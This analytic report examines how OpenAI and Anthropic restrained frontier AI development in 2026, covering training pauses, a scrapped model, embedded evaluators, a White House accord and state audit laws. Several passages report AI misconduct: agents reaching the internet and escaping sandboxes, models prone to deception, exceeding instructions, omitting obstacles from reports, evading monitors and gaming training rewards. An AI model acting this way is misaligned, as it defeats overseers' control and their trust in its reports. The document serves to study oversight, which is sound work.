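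The companies made all four decisions themselves, and their announcements do not name the people responsible. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions an internal Safety Advisory Group that may review such decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees them.

OpenAI's August halt was only partial. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the precautions, and estimates that the new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Under the new rules, staff who could not dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes were to pause the activity that had caused it.

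The incident of 20 September tested those arrangements. A monitor detected within 15 minutes that an agent had got onto the internet, but the automatic shutdown failed and someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). If the alert was of the most serious kind, OpenAI's staff missed their own deadline by roughly two hours. The company abandoned training that model.

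OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. The company repaired the flaws they used and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI resumed training too soon if those vulnerabilities were still open on 1 October.

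OpenAI kept one restriction after the pause. It now trains its frontier models using stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access. It will keep this rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company has not described those safeguards. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether OpenAI lifts the rule because the danger has fallen or because the rule has become inconvenient.

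#### The model OpenAI scrapped

In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more inclined to exceed its instructions. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* attributes the delay to worries raised by OpenAI's own researchers. This is better evidence of restraint than the training pauses, because OpenAI had a nearly finished product to sell and no harm to an outsider had forced it to act. It also suggests that employees who stay and object can change a decision. Jackson gives the company credit but finds it very worrying that a private company can make such a choice.

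GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, a few days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. OpenAI's complaints about the scrapped version concerned "staying within scope and authorization" and how the model described its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors, according to OpenAI's safety document, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

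One of the two complaints about GPT-6.1 concerned how it reported its work, and leaving out obstacles is a fault of that kind. The new model may still be much better than the scrapped one. Outsiders would need results for both models on the same tests to know whether OpenAI had fixed the fault or accepted more of it than before.

#### Anthropic's halts

On 19 August Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kinds of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its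 own. For several weeks it also withdrew the riskier tasks from the training of unreleased models. It resumed the tests with new safeguards, including software that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. By 31 August most of the training had restarted, but some high-risk tasks had yet to be reviewed. The blog post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* considers this pause smaller than OpenAI's.

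Anthropic had also stopped work earlier in the year, before any of these incidents became public. In February it threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model was learning to win rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of them. Around the same time it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped building most new features.

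No scandal forced these decisions, which makes them more impressive than the summer's pauses. But Anthropic would have had reasons to do much of this even if it did not fear catastrophe, because a model that cheats in training is a worse product and a company with valuable secrets needs good security.

### Slowing everyone at once

A company that stops alone may lose ground, so several measures are meant to slow the whole field. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published in July 2026 by employees of several AI companies, asked for a way to do this together. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed it, and the company has since called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing as soon as possible. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law, so companies probably need a government's help to coordinate lawfully.

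In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed outside evaluators in every company, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

Embedded evaluators would work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they could observe a model during training, question staff and check whether the company kept its promises. They would not slow development by themselves, but they could make an agreement to slow down possible, because a company is more likely to keep one if somebody it trusts can confirm that its rivals are keeping it too.

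Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access, and those with the most limited access need permission to publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

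OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised, because each group gets only what its own assessment needs. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

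Such access can reveal how fast a company is progressing. In an earlier project, separate from the embedded evaluators, METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. During those weeks, Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down.

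METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. The race model lends some support to this reasoning, because teams in the model take more risks when they can see each other's capabilities. In that model, the ideal evaluator would publish a company's precautions and keep its progress secret. But readers cannot check a conclusion without its evidence, and Anthropic's rivals have already learned from the headline finding that it is speeding up.

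The finding also raised doubts about Anthropic's framework. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, promised a report on where the company stands in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he and Cotra disagree, she can say so publicly but has no power to make the company act.

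Evaluators may also come to depend on the companies that choose them. METR takes no payment for its work, but companies give it free use of their models. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture's business includes helping clients adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation.

#### The accord and the audit laws

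On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It has had some effect, since OpenAI presented its November agreements with assessors as a way to honour it. But the accord does little about the race between companies, because a company can have an auditor and still develop AI as fast as it can.

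Laws are harder for companies to escape than their own pledges. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. However, a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification. The law would therefore punish a company that secretly broke a pledge to pause, but not one that openly withdrew the pledge, as Anthropic did. Illinois's SB 315 won't require audits until 2028, which is a long wait in such a fast-moving industry, but companies that expect an audit may start keeping better records before then.

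### Which motives the measures reach

| Measure | Motive it acts on | Who can enforce it | What it has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Habit | The company, and California if the company breaks its published rules | Parts of Astra's development, for a few weeks |
| Training pauses and the scrapped model | Habit | The company | Some training for weeks, and one release |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Rivalry | Nobody | Nothing so far |
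| Embedded evaluators | Habit, and rivalry if all companies have them | Evaluators can publish but not forbid | Nothing so far |
| White House accord | Rivalry, weakly | Nobody | Nothing so far |
| Illinois audits | Habit, and rivalry if they cover all the main competitors | The state, from 2028 | Not yet in force |

Most of the measures act on habit, the tendency of people to stop worrying about a danger once it is familiar. All the measures that have stopped work are of this kind. Measures against rivalry have so far produced promises and some information.

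None of these measures addresses curiosity. A company that holds a model back from the public still lets its researchers study it, and may give them more time to do so. OpenAI's new safety cases, written arguments that a model is safe enough to proceed, might help by accident, since volunteers in the curiosity experiments sought less information when they first had to predict the consequences. But the people who write a safety case usually want to see what the model can do. Biologists ask somebody less interested in the answer to review the experiment, and embedded evaluators could do the same for AI if they had the power to refuse approval.

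The measures also do not address pay as a motive. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, because they need to be independent. Yet the executives who decide whether Anthropic resumes training own a great many of its shares. No company seems to reward its staff for halting work, or to protect the value of their shares during a long halt.

### Whether restraint survives a high price

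People who trust the companies to restrain themselves can point out that OpenAI stopped training twice and threw away a model, though no law required it to. Anthropic took precautions in the spring that the public knew nothing about. The frameworks began as one company's voluntary policy and have spread to its rivals and into state law, so a company's promise can still have an effect after that company weakens it.

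Sceptics can answer that the halts were small compared with the dangers the companies fear. Suppose a company is developing AI twice as fast as a year ago and stops completely for 25 days, the combined length of OpenAI's two training pauses. Over the year it still makes 2 × 340/365, or about 1.86, times as much progress as before, so the halt offsets only a small part of the speed-up. The calculation is only illustrative, because OpenAI's pauses were partial and METR's estimate of a doubling concerns Anthropic.

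The summer's halts also followed incidents that were bad for business. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any company in that position would want to stop and fix the problem before it faced lawsuits or lost customers. The pauses are therefore good evidence that AI companies will stop for a danger that could soon hurt them, but much weaker evidence that they would stop for one that might kill everyone in several years without hurting the company before then. Anthropic's pledge was meant for that second kind of danger, and the company dropped it because of what its competitors were doing.

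On the whole, the sceptics have the stronger case about expensive restraint, mainly because there are no clear examples of it yet. The closest is OpenAI's scrapped model, but the company was selling a replacement within two months.

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers have reliable means of controlling them. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed keeping future models inside the companies, or not training more advanced ones at all, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays interviews by Axios with more than two dozen people. Anthropic confirmed that it had delayed a stage of pretraining to improve safety, and warned that a model can be dangerous even if it never leaves the company. Neither company has committed to a general halt. Stopping for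 long enough that a competitor could overtake them would be a harder test of restraint, since none of the halts of 2026 is known to have put a company at that disadvantage.
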